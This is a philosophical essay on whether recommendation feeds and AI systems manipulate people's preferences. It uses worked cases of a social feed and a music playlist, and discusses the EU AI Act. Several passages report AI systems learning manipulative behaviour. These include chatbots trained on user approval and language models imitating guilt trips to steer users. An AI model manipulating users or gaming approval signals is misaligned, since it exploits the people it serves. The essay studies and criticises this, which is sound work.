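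A recommender can also lead someone to a taste she is glad to have. Suppose Sharely plays Alice a song by a Malian guitarist because similar users stay on the site longer after hearing it. She loves it, and ten years later she still listens to him. If Brandon had played her the same song because he thought she would love it, she would have had the same chance to hear what was good about it. On Klenk's account, Sharely manipulated her, but Brandon would not have.

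Klenk anticipates this objection and accepts that many sales and other economic transactions will count as manipulative, since sellers often don't aim to reveal buyers' reasons. But he argues that manipulation isn't always a problem, and that we shouldn't build disapproval into the concept from the start. In 2020 he suggested that many everyday cases are at most slightly flawed, in that honest persuasion would have been better if it had worked equally well.

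This reply is consistent, but it makes the verdict much less informative. If manipulation includes a mother's promise of chocolate and Sharely's choice of a song, learning that a preference came from manipulation gives us little reason to doubt it. The reply also fits poorly with Klenk's later work on design, where he treats manipulation as something engineers should generally try to avoid. There he criticizes a broad definition by Kenton and colleagues because it may count too many things as manipulation. He also admits that his own account might imply that all generative AI is manipulative, which would blur the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses.

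Klenk raised the worry about AI in a 2020 paper, which argued that software detects only correlations, such as one between being in one's late twenties and liking travel. He concluded that software can't aim to reveal reasons because it can't grasp them, so its influence on people is probably always manipulative. In 2022 he became less sure, since something incapable of caring about reasons might be neither manipulative nor non-manipulative. The 2020 conclusion also doesn't follow if functions are what matter. Developers could score a tutoring program on whether students can later explain why an answer is right, and revealing reasons would then be part of the function of its outputs, even if the program didn't grasp those reasons.

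Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, gives a different reply, using a game of chess. Iago feigns an attack on one side of the board, then attacks on the other. He doesn't care whether Othello can see his reasons for acting, but Klenk denies that this is manipulation, because the rules of chess don't require such care. The same reply could imply that dance music, thrillers and perhaps interview suits aren't manipulative either. But it conflicts with Klenk's 2021 claim that people can manipulate each other even where nobody is expected to reveal reasons, as when friends are joking around, and that the context affects only whether the manipulation is wrong.

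The chess reply seems more promising for feeds. People don't generally expect a stream of comic videos to help them see what they have reason to do, but they do expect this of a chatbot that gives medical advice. Sharely is somewhere in between, since Alice uses it partly for fun and partly to find out what her friends are doing. To apply this version of the test, someone would have to work out what users are entitled to expect from each part of the site. Telos couldn't settle this just by labeling everything as entertainment.

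### A fault in the influencer or in the preference

Even if Sharely's method was manipulative, there may be nothing wrong with Alice's preference. Klenk says that his definition covers manipulative action and doesn't explain what it is to be manipulated. The difference matters in the song example because Alice could have the same love of the guitarist's music, supported by the same experience of listening to it, whether Brandon or Sharely introduced her to it.

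Klenk's 2022 chapter gives a separate account of being manipulated, on which a mental state or action is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. Klenk thinks indifferent influence can be such an injustice, because it violates a norm that people should take care to reveal reasons to each other. The injustice may be minor, and the resulting mental state may be accurate. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would have been true, but he could still have complained about how Iago led him to it. On this account, whether a preference is manipulated depends on its history rather than its content.

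But not every preference with an injustice in its history qualifies. Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher David Enoch in which kidnappers keep a woman in a cellar that contains almost nothing but a piano. She starts playing to pass the time and develops a passion for the piano. The kidnapping helped cause her passion, but Klenk doesn't think the injustice explains it in the right way, since she would have developed the same passion in similar circumstances without the injustice.

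Alice's enjoyment of concerts resembles the captive's love of the piano, since she would probably have enjoyed them just as much if Brandon had suggested the idea. Her belief that her friends were out every night is more like Othello's belief about Desdemona, because it came directly from how the algorithm selected the photographs. If she still went out in March mainly because she believed this, then on Klenk's account she would have grounds to say that her preference was manipulated, provided the selection was an injustice to her.

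## Whether there can be manipulation without intention

Nobody at Telos decided that Alice should think her friends were out every night. Many philosophers would conclude that nobody manipulated her, because they think influence is manipulation only if the influencer has a certain intention or motive, conscious or not. But they disagree about what the intention has to be, and a company could meet the weaker versions of this intention requirement without meeting the stronger ones.

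### How much intention manipulation takes

Noggle's 1996 definition is among the most demanding because it requires the manipulator to be trying to make someone fall short of an ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar account by Massimo Renzo, in which the manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. On either account, Telos manipulated Alice only if someone there meant to impair her thinking.

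Marcia Baron argued in 2014 that a person can manipulate someone without intending to impair their thinking. The manipulator need only aim to get someone to do what he wants and be reckless about how he does it. A salesman who will say anything to close a sale fits this description, even though he would be happy for the customer to think clearly as long as she bought the car. Baron adds that a manipulator needn't be aware of his own intention.

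Kate Manne's example of Joan makes it plausible that manipulation doesn't require conscious intention. Joan gives extravagant gifts to relatives who, she thinks, pay her too little attention. The gifts look like an attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, but Joan doesn't consciously intend that. Manne also suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to. Someone who thinks manipulation requires conscious intention can deny that Joan is manipulative, but they would have to say the same about small children, who often seem manipulative before they can form complicated plans.

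An unconscious motive is still a motive, so Joan's case doesn't show that manipulation can occur without any intention. Barnhill's definition leaves that possibility open. Allen Wood goes further and accepts "manipulation without a manipulator". He also explores how manipulation relates to the Marxist idea of ideology, in which widely shared beliefs help the powerful exploit everyone else, whether or not anyone planned it. If Wood is right, the feed could have manipulated Alice even if nobody at Telos had any relevant aim.

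### Mud, yawns and a stranger's face

Without an intention requirement, we could define manipulation as any influence that bypasses someone's reasoning or leaves her with a faulty belief, desire or emotion. This would make it easy to say that feeds manipulate people, but the definition would also cover too much, as Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson showed in *Manipulative machines* (2022). In one of their cases, Jane mistakes a streak of mud for a crack, and the mud gives her a false belief without manipulating her.

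They retell another of their cases in *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (Cardiff University, 2024). Daniel has been sober for three months and has recently left a destructive relationship that revolved around drinking. At dinner with friends, he sees someone who looks very much like his former partner, and he suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger's appearance has affected his desires without engaging his reasoning, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him.

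Nys and Engelen (2022), in *Commercial Online Choice Architecture*, call this the Catch All Problem. Their example is yawning, which is contagious and bypasses people's reasoning. Someone who yawns because he is tired isn't manipulating the people who yawn after him.

Nys and Engelen also argue that a definition based only on methods can't explain what is wrong with manipulation. A customer may choose a lager because it is at eye level, whether the pub's owner put it there on purpose or without thinking. Her decision is equally unreflective either way. If the fault lay in how she decided, we would have to find fault with most ordinary decisions too. They conclude that manipulation requires intention, and that the manipulator's intention is at least part of what makes manipulation worrying.

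Graff gives a version of Alice's story that supports the same conclusion. The party photographs have left her dissatisfied, but instead of seeing an advertisement, she happens to get a message from Brandon asking if she'd like to go to the concert. She may decide just as badly as she would have after the advertisement, but Brandon didn't know she was dissatisfied, and nobody would say he had manipulated her.

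These cases show that manipulation requires more than non-rational influence, but they don't show that the missing element is intention. In each case, it is also true that the influence didn't occur because of its effect on the person. The mud isn't there because it looks like a crack, and the stranger doesn't look the way he does because of how it affects Daniel. Brandon would have sent the same message at the same time even if Alice had been in a good mood.

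### The explanation condition

Pepp and colleagues use this common feature to replace the intention requirement. Their explanation condition applies to any X and Y, including people, animals, institutions and machines. If some behavior or feature of X has a certain influence on Y, it is manipulation only if

- the behavior or feature occurs in X partly because it tends to have that influence on Y, or on others relevantly like Y.

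The mud, the stranger's face and Brandon's message all fail this condition. Suppose instead that Daniel had seen the same face in a bar's advertisement, because an algorithm had learned that people with his history click when the person pictured looks like a former partner. The face would affect him in the same way, but the advertisement would show it because it affects people like him.

Cardiff University's post applies the condition to an imaginary engineer at Instagram, who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that interest people, as measured by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the algorithm shows Americans of all political views extreme right-wing videos that call for insurrection, along with advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathize with the videos, while others find them repulsive but can't look away. The engineer had no idea this would happen,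 but the condition is still satisfied, since the videos appear partly because they get people to watch more than they would rationally choose to.

Alice's feed satisfies it too. Sharely showed her the photographs and then the advertisement because that sequence had worked on people with similar profiles. The phrase "others relevantly like Y" matters because the algorithm may never have tried the sequence on Alice.

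It's less obvious which of the feed's effects help to explain what it shows, since the algorithm's score counts only clicks. If the photographs get clicks by making people envious, then without the envy they would have got fewer clicks and the algorithm would probably have shown something else. So the envy helps to explain why the algorithm showed them. By the same reasoning, the photographs' tendency to create a lasting taste for nights out is part of the explanation only if that taste raised the algorithm's score.

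The condition also gives plausible results for people who have no conscious plan. Joan may never think about guilt, but she satisfies the condition if she keeps giving extravagant gifts because relatives who feel guilty call her more often. So does a toddler who keeps throwing tantrums because tantrums have gotten him candy.

But many innocent influences also satisfy this condition. A teacher uses a particular example because it helps pupils understand fractions, and babies probably cry partly because crying gets parents to feed them. The condition is necessary for manipulation but not sufficient, so Pepp and colleagues combine it with the idea that manipulation tends to bypass rational decision-making. This brings back the problem of what counts as bypassing. For beliefs, the trickery account offers a clearer standard. If Sharely's selection gave Alice a false picture of how her friends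 live, and the algorithm made that selection partly because such false pictures get clicks, there is a good case for calling the selection manipulation.

Pepp and colleagues consider three ways of understanding their proposal. It might describe the concept of manipulation that people already have, in which case algorithms can literally manipulate people. Alternatively, manipulation might strictly require an intention, and people might be speaking loosely when they say a feed manipulates them. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, describe this as using the concept as if machines could manipulate us. Or the proposal might be an improved concept that we should adopt because it would help us assign responsibility and prevent harm.

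The choice affects what we can conclude about Alice's preference. If calling the feed manipulative is only loose talk, like saying that a virus tricks the immune system, we can't assume that the usual moral objections to manipulation apply. An improved concept would need its own justification. If its purpose is to help us prevent harm, it may be a good guide to which feeds to regulate, but we would still need an argument that the preferences those feeds produce lose authority.

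### Explaining a feed that nobody understands

Graff thinks the explanation condition is a good start and accounts for the difference between Brandon's message and the feed. But he objects that it is often hard to say what explains a particular influence. Sharely's algorithm is a deep neural network, whose outputs depend on a vast number of learned numerical settings, and Graff says such outputs are often impossible to explain. He doesn't think Telos should escape criticism just because nobody can explain how its algorithm works.

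This objection is strongest when someone asks about a single output. Perhaps nobody can say why Sharely showed Alice one photograph of a friend in a club at 9:40 p.m. rather than another. But it is much easier to explain why the algorithm tends to show party photographs to people like her before it shows them advertisements for tickets. Its training favored settings that produced more clicks, and this order produced more. Similarly, before biologists knew which gene made some moths dark, they could explain that dark moths became common in sooty English woods because birds ate more of the pale ones.

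This kind of explanation can also be tested without understanding how the algorithm works internally. Telos could retrain the algorithm without counting clicks on ticket advertisements, to see whether the sequence disappears. To find out whether a false belief helps produce the clicks, it could show some users the same photographs with a note saying that most of their friends stayed at home that week. If those users clicked less, the false belief was probably part of the reason. Williams and colleagues could compare their chatbot's behavior before and after training it on simulated users' approval, so they had good reason to attribute the change to the feedback.

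However, the selection process doesn't explain why every item was shown. Many systems show a few posts at random to see how people respond. If Alice's first party photograph was one of these, its influence wasn't the reason the system showed it, although it affected her in the same way as the later ones. This matters less for a preference that developed over a whole winter, since a few random posts probably contributed little to it.

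The bedtime campaign on the Chinese video platform shows that the explanation for what users see can change over time. The company's intention explains the reminders. But if Luo and colleagues are right, the extra celebrity videos that followed appeared because of how users had responded, and they worked against that intention. Those videos were not necessarily manipulative, since people may simply have liked them.

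Language models raise a harder problem. Carroll and colleagues point out that a model can learn to manipulate by imitating text people have written, without any reward for influencing anyone. Suppose a chatbot makes Alice feel guilty because its training data contained many guilt trips. The people who wrote them presumably did so because guilt trips work, so the chatbot's guilt trips are indirectly connected to their usual effect on people. The explanation condition leaves open whether an indirect connection is enough. The condition is more clearly met if the company then trains the chatbot on users' responses and the guilt trips become more frequent.

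### Looking for the intention at Telos

If manipulation requires an intention, we need to find one in the company, its staff or the algorithm. Graff argues that we can't safely attribute one to any of them.

Philosophers disagree about whether companies can have intentions, and most accounts of group intentions reduce them to the intentions of individuals. We could instead say that a company intends whatever best explains its decisions and public statements. But companies control their public statements carefully, so those statements are poor evidence of what they intend. Graff adds that any intention we could establish this way would probably be too general to count as manipulative.

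The staff may not have the intention either. One team at Telos might build the algorithm, another choose its objective and a third sell the advertisements. Perhaps nobody on these teams could have foreseen what would happen to Alice, even though the company as a whole could have. Jongepier and Klenk report a similar view from Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt, who think that manipulation driven by maximizing engagement emerges from many people's actions and can't be traced to any individual's intentions.

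Graff says the idea that algorithms have intentions is too controversial for critics of social media to base their case on.

Nys and Engelen think we can avoid most of these difficulties by treating platforms as tools. We don't need to ask whether a billboard has intentions, because the company that put it up does. Likewise, companies deliberately design websites and apps to make money by influencing people. As evidence, Nys and Engelen quote Google's advice that developers consider several ways of making money from an app if they want to maximize revenue.

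Graff replies that this quotation doesn't show how Google means to influence anyone. He is right, but Nys and Engelen also cite better evidence. Facebook's founding president said the company tried to take up as much of people's time and attention as possible by "exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology", which describes the method as well as the goal. This is only one founder's account, though, and it doesn't show that anyone intended the particular influences that Facebook's algorithms later found.

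The billboard comparison is also imperfect, because someone chooses the picture on a billboard, usually with an idea of how it is supposed to work, and nobody chose Alice's photographs. Telos is more like a company that pays its salespeople on commission and never asks how they make their sales.

Baron's version of the intention requirement fits such a company well. Telos's managers set the algorithm's objective to keep people on the site and clicking on advertisements, and we can say they did this intentionally without a theory of group minds. If they also knew that the algorithm might exploit people's weaknesses and didn't care, they had both the aim and the recklessness that Baron describes. Graff's argument is therefore much stronger against accounts that require an intention to lead people astray than against Baron's.

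### Recklessness and negligence

Lawyers usually distinguish recklessness, which involves knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, from negligence, which requires only that a reasonable person would have noticed the risk and taken more care. If Telos's managers have read complaints from users who feel miserable after an evening on Sharely, and they leave the algorithm as it is, they may be reckless. If it has never occurred to them that the algorithm could exploit envy, they are at most negligent, and Baron's account doesn't cover them.

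The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation raises the possibility that we could call an algorithm manipulative, even if nobody intended it to manipulate, because its designer took too little care to prevent it from influencing people manipulatively. But then the verdict would depend on how careful the designer was. Suppose two companies run identical feeds that make users envious. One company spent a year looking for harmful effects and missed this one, while the other never looked. It would be odd to say that only the second feed manipulated its users, although the second company is more to blame.

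It makes more sense to use negligence to decide who is responsible, and a different test to decide whether the influence was manipulative. Pepp and colleagues take this approach. They regard the algorithm itself as the manipulator, but say companies must take appropriate precautions before releasing it.

Graff also relies on negligence, but he doesn't take a position on whether the influence is manipulation. He holds that online influence is pro tanto wrong if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained. He compares this to a housing company whose negligence causes a building to collapse on its tenants, which is wrong whatever the company intended. Nys and Engelen emphasize intention, but they partly agree. They say a company does wrong if it foreseeably undermines some users' autonomy, even if it only wants to sell things.

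A standard based on risk has a practical advantage, since regulators wouldn't have to prove that a feed undermined any particular person's autonomy. In Graff's example, we can say that a landlord wrongly exposed a tenant to asbestos without knowing whether she will develop cancer. But showing that Telos was negligent doesn't show that anything is wrong with what Alice now wants. A preference she acquired on a risky feed may be sound, just as the tenant may be healthy.

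### Intent in the machine

Some researchers have tried to define intent for artificial systems without claiming that they have minds. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behavior if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behavior affects some objective. They want to separate systematic manipulation from behavior that happens by chance. They also stress that designers remain responsible for what their systems do.

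They summarize a 2018 definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. Roughly, a system intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and had no alternative with a higher expected score. That score depends on the system's utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, and its world model, which predicts what each action will lead to. By this definition, Sharely's algorithm may well have intended to show Alice the photographs, but it could have intended this without intending to make her envious.

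Henry Ashton's most basic definition, from 2022, deals with results and draws on criminal law. A system intends a result if

- it could have acted differently,
- it can observe whether the result occurs,
- it foresees that its action will cause the result, and
- the result benefits it.

Sharely's algorithm could easily meet these conditions for Alice's click, which it predicts, records and is rewarded for. It probably doesn't meet them for her envy, which may raise its score but which it can't observe directly and may not represent at all. On Ashton's definition, then, the algorithm could intend to get a click without intending the faulty emotion that produces it. This would make it closer to Baron's idea of a manipulator than to Noggle's.

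Anyone applying either definition would need to know what the system is optimizing for and what it predicts. Telos has a record of the objective it used in training, but the algorithm's predictions about Alice may be implicit in its settings rather than stored in a readable form. Carroll and colleagues note that this problem is common in language models and in systems that learn by trial and error without building an explicit model of the world. They suggest that interpretability research, which studies what happens inside such systems, may eventually help. An outsider who can see only Alice's feed would have little chance of applying either definition.

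In 2021 Zachary Kenton and colleagues defined manipulation by language models without mentioning intent. One of their conditions is that the person's response benefits the system, which they think we can check by looking at the system's objective. Carroll and colleagues reply that the objective isn't always enough, because a model may have learned manipulative behavior from its training data. To check for that, someone would need access to the data and the rest of the training setup.

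In 2022 Kenton and colleagues proposed a test for whether a system is an agent, which Carroll and colleagues think could also help to measure intent. Roughly, an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose party photographs stopped making people click on advertisements. If the algorithm would then learn to show Alice something else, this is evidence that it shows her the photographs because of their effect. The test requires changing how users respond and watching what the algorithm learns, but not reading the algorithm's internal settings. This is practical in a simulation, or for a company that can retrain its own system, but not for Alice.

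This test checks for almost the same thing as the explanation condition. People who disagree about whether an algorithm can really intend anything could therefore agree on the evidence and disagree only about whether to call it intention.

### The European Union's ban

Legislators have faced the same problem. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behavior. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and so causes them to make one they wouldn't otherwise have made, which causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

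The word "purposefully" seems to require intention, while "or the effect" seems to make it unnecessary. We could reconcile them by saying that a company must choose the technique on purpose but needn't aim to distort anyone's behavior. The ban then wouldn't cover manipulative techniques that an algorithm learned and nobody chose.

The European Commission interprets the ban more broadly in its 2025 guidelines, under which it can apply to a system that manipulates people without anyone having meant it to. For example, the system may have learned manipulative techniques from its training data or been rewarded for them when it was trained on human feedback. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on thumbs-up feedback are an example of the second. The guidelines aren't binding, however, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the article means.

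The Act's preamble adds that a company needn't have intended to cause significant harm. But it also says that we may not be able to assume the company intended to distort behavior if the distortion comes from outside factors it couldn't reasonably foresee or control. This is close to a negligence standard, because the company's position depends partly on what it could have foreseen and prevented.

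Even on the Commission's broad interpretation, Sharely probably didn't break this rule when it led Alice to buy two concert tickets, because buying them did her no significant harm. The preamble includes harm that builds up over time, so Sharely might have broken the rule if a winter of going out had ruined her health or her finances. Still, the ban covers a change in what she wants only if the change leads her to a harmful decision.

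## Whether the influencer's own objective taints the preference

The European ban covers techniques and their harmful effects. A company that avoids both may still tune its feed to make money, and some people would distrust the resulting preferences for that reason alone. To find out whether they are right, we need cases that differ only in the influencer's aim.

### One playlist from five sources

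Maya has never paid much attention to jazz. From January to June she hears the same few hundred songs in the same order, and by the summer she loves jazz and would rather listen to it than to the pop she used to play. Suppose the order came from one of these sources:

- a friend who thought she would love jazz
- a feed scored on how many minutes she listens
- a random shuffle
- a feed scored on how she rates the music a month later
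- a feed whose target she chose herself

Nobody lies to Maya, she can skip any song, and she soon forgets where the playlist came from. In practice the five sources would almost never produce the same playlist. Even 20 songs can be put in more than two quintillion orders, so a shuffle would almost certainly not match the friend's playlist. But imagining that all five match lets us hold fixed everything Maya hears and feels. If her love of jazz has less authority when it comes from the feed scored on minutes than when it comes from the shuffle, the source must explain the difference.

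Renzo (2021), in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, compares three versions of a case in which Bianca attacks Clint, who is innocent, because she reasonably believes that he is about to set off a bomb. In the first, Al, who dislikes Clint, has misled her on purpose. In the second, odd lighting has created an optical illusion. In the third, Al has made an honest mistake and passed it on. Renzo is willing to grant that Bianca exercises her agency equally well in all three and is equally responsible for what she does. But he thinks Al's deception matters, because it means Al owes it to her to bear the burden of her mistake. If Clint can save himself by harming either of them, he should harm Al. If harming Al wouldn't save him, Bianca is in the same position as if an illusion had misled her.

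So the source of an influence can matter even if it doesn't affect how well the person reasons. But Bianca, unlike Maya, is wrong about a fact. Renzo also sets aside cases in which a manipulator gives someone new values or goals, which are closer to a new love of jazz. His cases suggest where to look for a difference, but they don't show that Maya's case has one.

### A selection that ignores what is good for her

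The feed scored on minutes would have played Maya jazz as long as it kept her listening, whether or not loving jazz was good for her. So her loving it now seems to be no sign that it is good for her. Graff makes a similar point about social media algorithms, saying that their training is "blind" to whether what they show people gives them reasons, and that it would be "very fortuitous" if the reasons they made salient matched a user's own projects. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) includes a related, more general argument that manipulation replaces people's choices with those of outsiders, who are likely to lack critical information because people usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do.

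Some invented numbers help show how far this argument goes. Say that jazz suits Maya if she would keep enjoying it for years without it crowding out anything she cares about more. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that it suits her, and that after six months of an ordinary shuffle, 40% of the people jazz suits love it, compared with 10% of the people it doesn't suit. If Maya is one of those who love it, the chance that it suits her rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%.

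A feed that has learned what keeps people listening might win over 90% of the people jazz suits and 60% of the others. Maya's love of jazz would raise the chance that it suits her only to 60%. Her love of jazz is stronger evidence if the friend introduced her to it than if the feed or the shuffle did, because the friend's choice to play it is also evidence that it suits her. If the friend plays jazz to 70% of the people it would suit and only 20% of the others, and they respond as the shuffle's listeners do, the chance is 93%.

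The shuffle is completely insensitive to what is good for Maya, yet in this example her love of jazz is good evidence that jazz suits her, because her own taste makes her much more likely to take to it if it does. The feed's insensitivity is a problem because the feed is also very persuasive, which makes her response depend less on what suits her.

However, the 60% figure is for a feed that found an unusually persuasive sequence of songs, whereas the 80% figure is for an ordinary shuffle. If the shuffle happened to produce the feed's sequence, it would win over the same people, and Maya's love of jazz would be equally weak evidence. Once we know how a sequence affects people, it doesn't matter who chose it, unless they knew something else about Maya, as the friend did. The source is only a clue to how persuasive the songs were, though a useful one, because we seldom have better information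 about that.

Maya's later experience is also evidence. Suppose she cancels her subscription and still loves jazz a year later, as do 80% of the converts whom jazz suits and 20% of the others. The chance that jazz suits her is now 94% if she started with an ordinary shuffle and 86% if she started with the persuasive feed. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 8, and more years of listening would shrink it further.

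This evidence is weaker if she stays on the feed, which continues to select what she hears. A year of happy listening to jazz also can't rule out that she would have loved folk music even more if the feed had played her that instead.

### Being put to use

Another argument concerns how the influencer uses Maya rather than what her preference is evidence of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Renzo has since argued that a manipulator uses people in a special way, by making their capacity to act on reasons serve his own ends. The manipulator needs the person to deliberate, because her deliberation is part of his plan. Renzo thinks this is true even of someone who manipulates you into reaching a goal you already have. Such a manipulator cares about your happiness but doesn't leave you free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

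The company that owns the feed profits when Maya decides that a song is worth hearing, but so does a concert hall. For Renzo, manipulation also requires the influencer to intentionally make someone fail to respond properly to her reasons. If jazz is worth loving, and Maya loves it for how it sounds, she hasn't failed in this way. Cohen argues in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* that not every case of manipulation involves exploitation. If he is right, we couldn't infer that the company had exploited Maya even if we knew that it had manipulated her.

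It is also unclear whether the feed itself can use anyone. Klenk begins his chapter on technology and injustice with the film *Ex Machina*, in which an android called Ava pretends to love an engineer so that he will help her escape. Ava wants to get out, so it makes sense to say that she uses him. A music feed has a target, but it needn't want anything. If having ends requires having wants or intentions, the feed has no ends for Maya to serve.

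We could instead say that the company uses Maya, with the feed as its tool. Jongepier and Wieland argued in 2022 that the corporations and political groups behind manipulative online practices act wrongly because they treat people as "a mere means". They contrast this with the more common approach of asking what risks a practice poses to people's autonomy, which makes the verdict depend on whether those risks are real. On their view, a company could wrong Maya even if discovering jazz greatly improved her life.

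But the company can wrong Maya without making her preference defective. Suppose the company goes bankrupt and nobody notices that one of its servers is still running. The feed still chooses songs that keep people listening, but nobody earns anything from it. If Maya discovers jazz through the feed after the bankruptcy, no one has used her. Yet it would be odd to call her love of jazz more authentically her own than if she had discovered it before, since the songs, her response and the feed's way of choosing are the same in both cases.

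As with Telos and Alice, the company's purpose does limit what it can say in its own defense. If Maya complains that she has spent too many evenings on the app, the company can't fully answer her by pointing out that she loves jazz, since it cultivated that love to fill those evenings. Renzo similarly says that Al has duties to Bianca that nobody else has, and gives the example of someone who manipulates a customer into buying a needlessly expensive insurance policy and therefore owes her the extra cost. Likewise, the company might owe Maya a refund without anyone else having to discount her love of jazz.

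### Steering and luck

A feed can adjust to Maya's responses, but a shuffle can't. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) discusses an argument by Gideon Yaffe that would make this difference important. Yaffe imagines a captor who confines someone to a dark room from an early age to make him too docile to threaten a monarch. Another person grows up in the same conditions through misfortune. If the captive started to rebel, the captor would make him docile again, but nobody would correct the unlucky person. Yaffe says that for people manipulated in this way, "fewer lives are available". He doesn't think this kind of correction requires an intention, so a feed could in principle do it.

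But a feed scored on minutes would have steered Maya back to long hours of listening, not to jazz. If she had started skipping the jazz, it would have tried something else, such as pop, podcasts or the sound of rain. A friend determined to convert her to jazz, by contrast, might have kept sending her John Coltrane records. Yaffe's argument therefore casts more doubt on Maya's preference for spending her evenings listening than on her preference for jazz. It would apply to jazz too if jazz lovers listened for longer than others, since a feed with a long enough horizon would then have an incentive to keep her tastes from changing.

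De Marco and Cyr raise two problems for such explanations. First, manipulation doesn't seem to require a manipulator who stands by to correct the victim. If someone rewrites a person's values overnight and then dies, the victim still seems unfree, even though nobody is left to correct her. Second, standing by doesn't seem to be enough to make someone unfree. In a kind of case that goes back to Harry Frankfurt, a neuroscientist is ready to intervene if a man is about to make the wrong choice, but the man makes the right one without any help. Many philosophers think the man is responsible for his choice. Similarly, if Maya loved the first jazz song she heard and never wavered, the feed's readiness to adjust made no difference to her.

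Alfred Mele describes a case in which the manipulation is mild. Carl has given up snacks for six months but gets a few urges a day, all of which he can resist. A manipulator then flashes subliminal messages that give him about one more urge a day, and he gives in to about 5% of these. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating a snack depends on whether the urge came from the manipulator. This suggests that a small push from a feed doesn't make much difference to responsibility either. But responsibility isn't the same as authority, since Carl may be to blame for eating the snack and still be right that the urge doesn't represent what he wants.

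The difference between steering and luck is clearer across a large number of people. If a million people listen to shuffled music, some will come to love jazz, some folk, and many will acquire no new tastes. If they all use the feed scored on minutes, their tastes will tend to move towards whatever keeps people listening longest, even the tastes of people it doesn't suit. This may be a good reason to regulate the feed, but it doesn't show whether Maya is one of those people.

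A company's purpose in shaping people's tastes may affect what it has done and what it owes, even if chance shapes everyone's tastes anyway. Defenders of feeds might say that the role of chance means the company's influence can't matter much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good reply to a similar defense of nudges. People on a packed subway car can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle Jones to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival is late for his interview. Jones's purpose affects what Jones has done and what he owes, although the rival would have been just as late if the crowd had pushed him out by accident.

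### Other people who profit from tastes

Many of the people who shape our tastes want something from us. Charles Dickens published his novels in installments and needed readers to buy the next one. The owner of a record shop with too many jazz albums may play them all afternoon to sell them. If a profit motive were enough to taint a preference, we would have to doubt many people's love of novels and records. Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument in reply to John Kenneth Galbraith's attack on advertising.

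An influencer can also be less than candid without seeming to taint the resulting preference. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan describes a teacher who gets students interested in her field by feigning uncritical enthusiasm and ignoring problems that might put off a beginner. The teacher presumably does this for the students' benefit, but one worried about enrollment might do the same. A student who is still absorbed in the subject ten years later, and knows its problems well by then, has little reason to care which motive her teacher had.

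But Dickens and the shopkeeper have much less power than a feed. Dickens couldn't rewrite a chapter for each reader based on where she had stopped the night before. The shopkeeper sees his customers' faces and may be embarrassed to sell them something they'll regret, so he responds to more than his sales. These examples show that an influencer's self-interest isn't enough to make a preference illegitimate, but self-interest may still do harm when it guides a system that can adapt to millions of people at once.

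The feed is better thought of as having a conflict of interest. Suppose a doctor receives a fee each time she prescribes a certain drug. She may prescribe it only to patients who need it, but they should know about the fee, because it gives her a motive that has nothing to do with their health. An influencer has a conflict of interest whenever it stands to gain from something that could diverge from the person's interests, even if it hasn't yet.

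Courts treat such conflicts more strictly. A higher court may throw out a ruling because the judge owned shares in one of the companies involved, without asking whether the ruling was right. This makes sense partly because another judge can rehear the case. But Maya can't relive the same six months with a different feed, and disregarding her love of jazz would take away something she values, perhaps with good reason. It seems better for her to get a second opinion, as a careful patient would.

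### Ratings a month later

A feed scored on Maya's later ratings seems to have much less of a conflict. After a month, any passing mood is over, and she can say whether the music was worth her time. Playing songs that she leaves on only because she is too tired to change them doesn't raise the feed's score.

But by the time the listener rates the music in June, the feed has been influencing her since January. It can raise its score by finding music that she likes or by making her easier to please. Suppose it could lead her either to jazz or to bland background music. If she became a jazz lover, she would be rather picky and would rate a typical month 7 out of 10. If she became used to background music, she would expect less and would rate a typical month 9. The feed will choose the background music for its higher rating, even though in January she would have given it 3 and the jazz 6.

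We can't settle this from her January ratings alone. A lot of jazz sounds chaotic to people who haven't heard much of it. If Maya would have given an album 4 in January and gives it 8 in June, she may have learned to hear things in it that she used to miss, or she may have lowered her expectations. We can't tell which from the higher rating. It would help to know whether she can now tell a good solo from a dull one, and whether she still enjoys jazz after a few weeks without it.

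Greenspan suggests another standard. She says that manipulated people may not share the manipulator's aim at first but might have shared it if they had seen the whole picture, and that they may acknowledge this afterwards. However, someone can approve afterwards even if she would not have agreed beforehand with full information. In June, Maya might say that she is perfectly happy with background music, although in January she would have refused if she had understood how her tastes would change. Her approval means more if she would have given it at both times.

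An average rating also leaves out the people who never rate. Suppose 100 people try a feed, 40 leave in irritation without rating it, and the other 60 rate the music 9. The average rating is 9, but if the 40 who left would have given it 2, the average across all 100 would be 6.2. A feed that kept all 100 people and got a 7 from each would have served them better but scored lower.

The wording of the question matters too. When Maya rates last month's songs, she is using her current taste. If the company asked whether she was glad her taste had changed, she would have to evaluate the taste itself. Her answer would be closer to what we want to know, but people tend to be glad of the tastes they have. If the feed had led her to folk music instead, she would probably have been glad of that too.

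A high rating also becomes weaker evidence once a system selects for high ratings, for the same reason that Maya's love of jazz was weaker evidence when it came from a very persuasive feed. If the company wants to know whether its feed is good for people, it should ask them something the feed isn't scored on.

### A target of her own choosing

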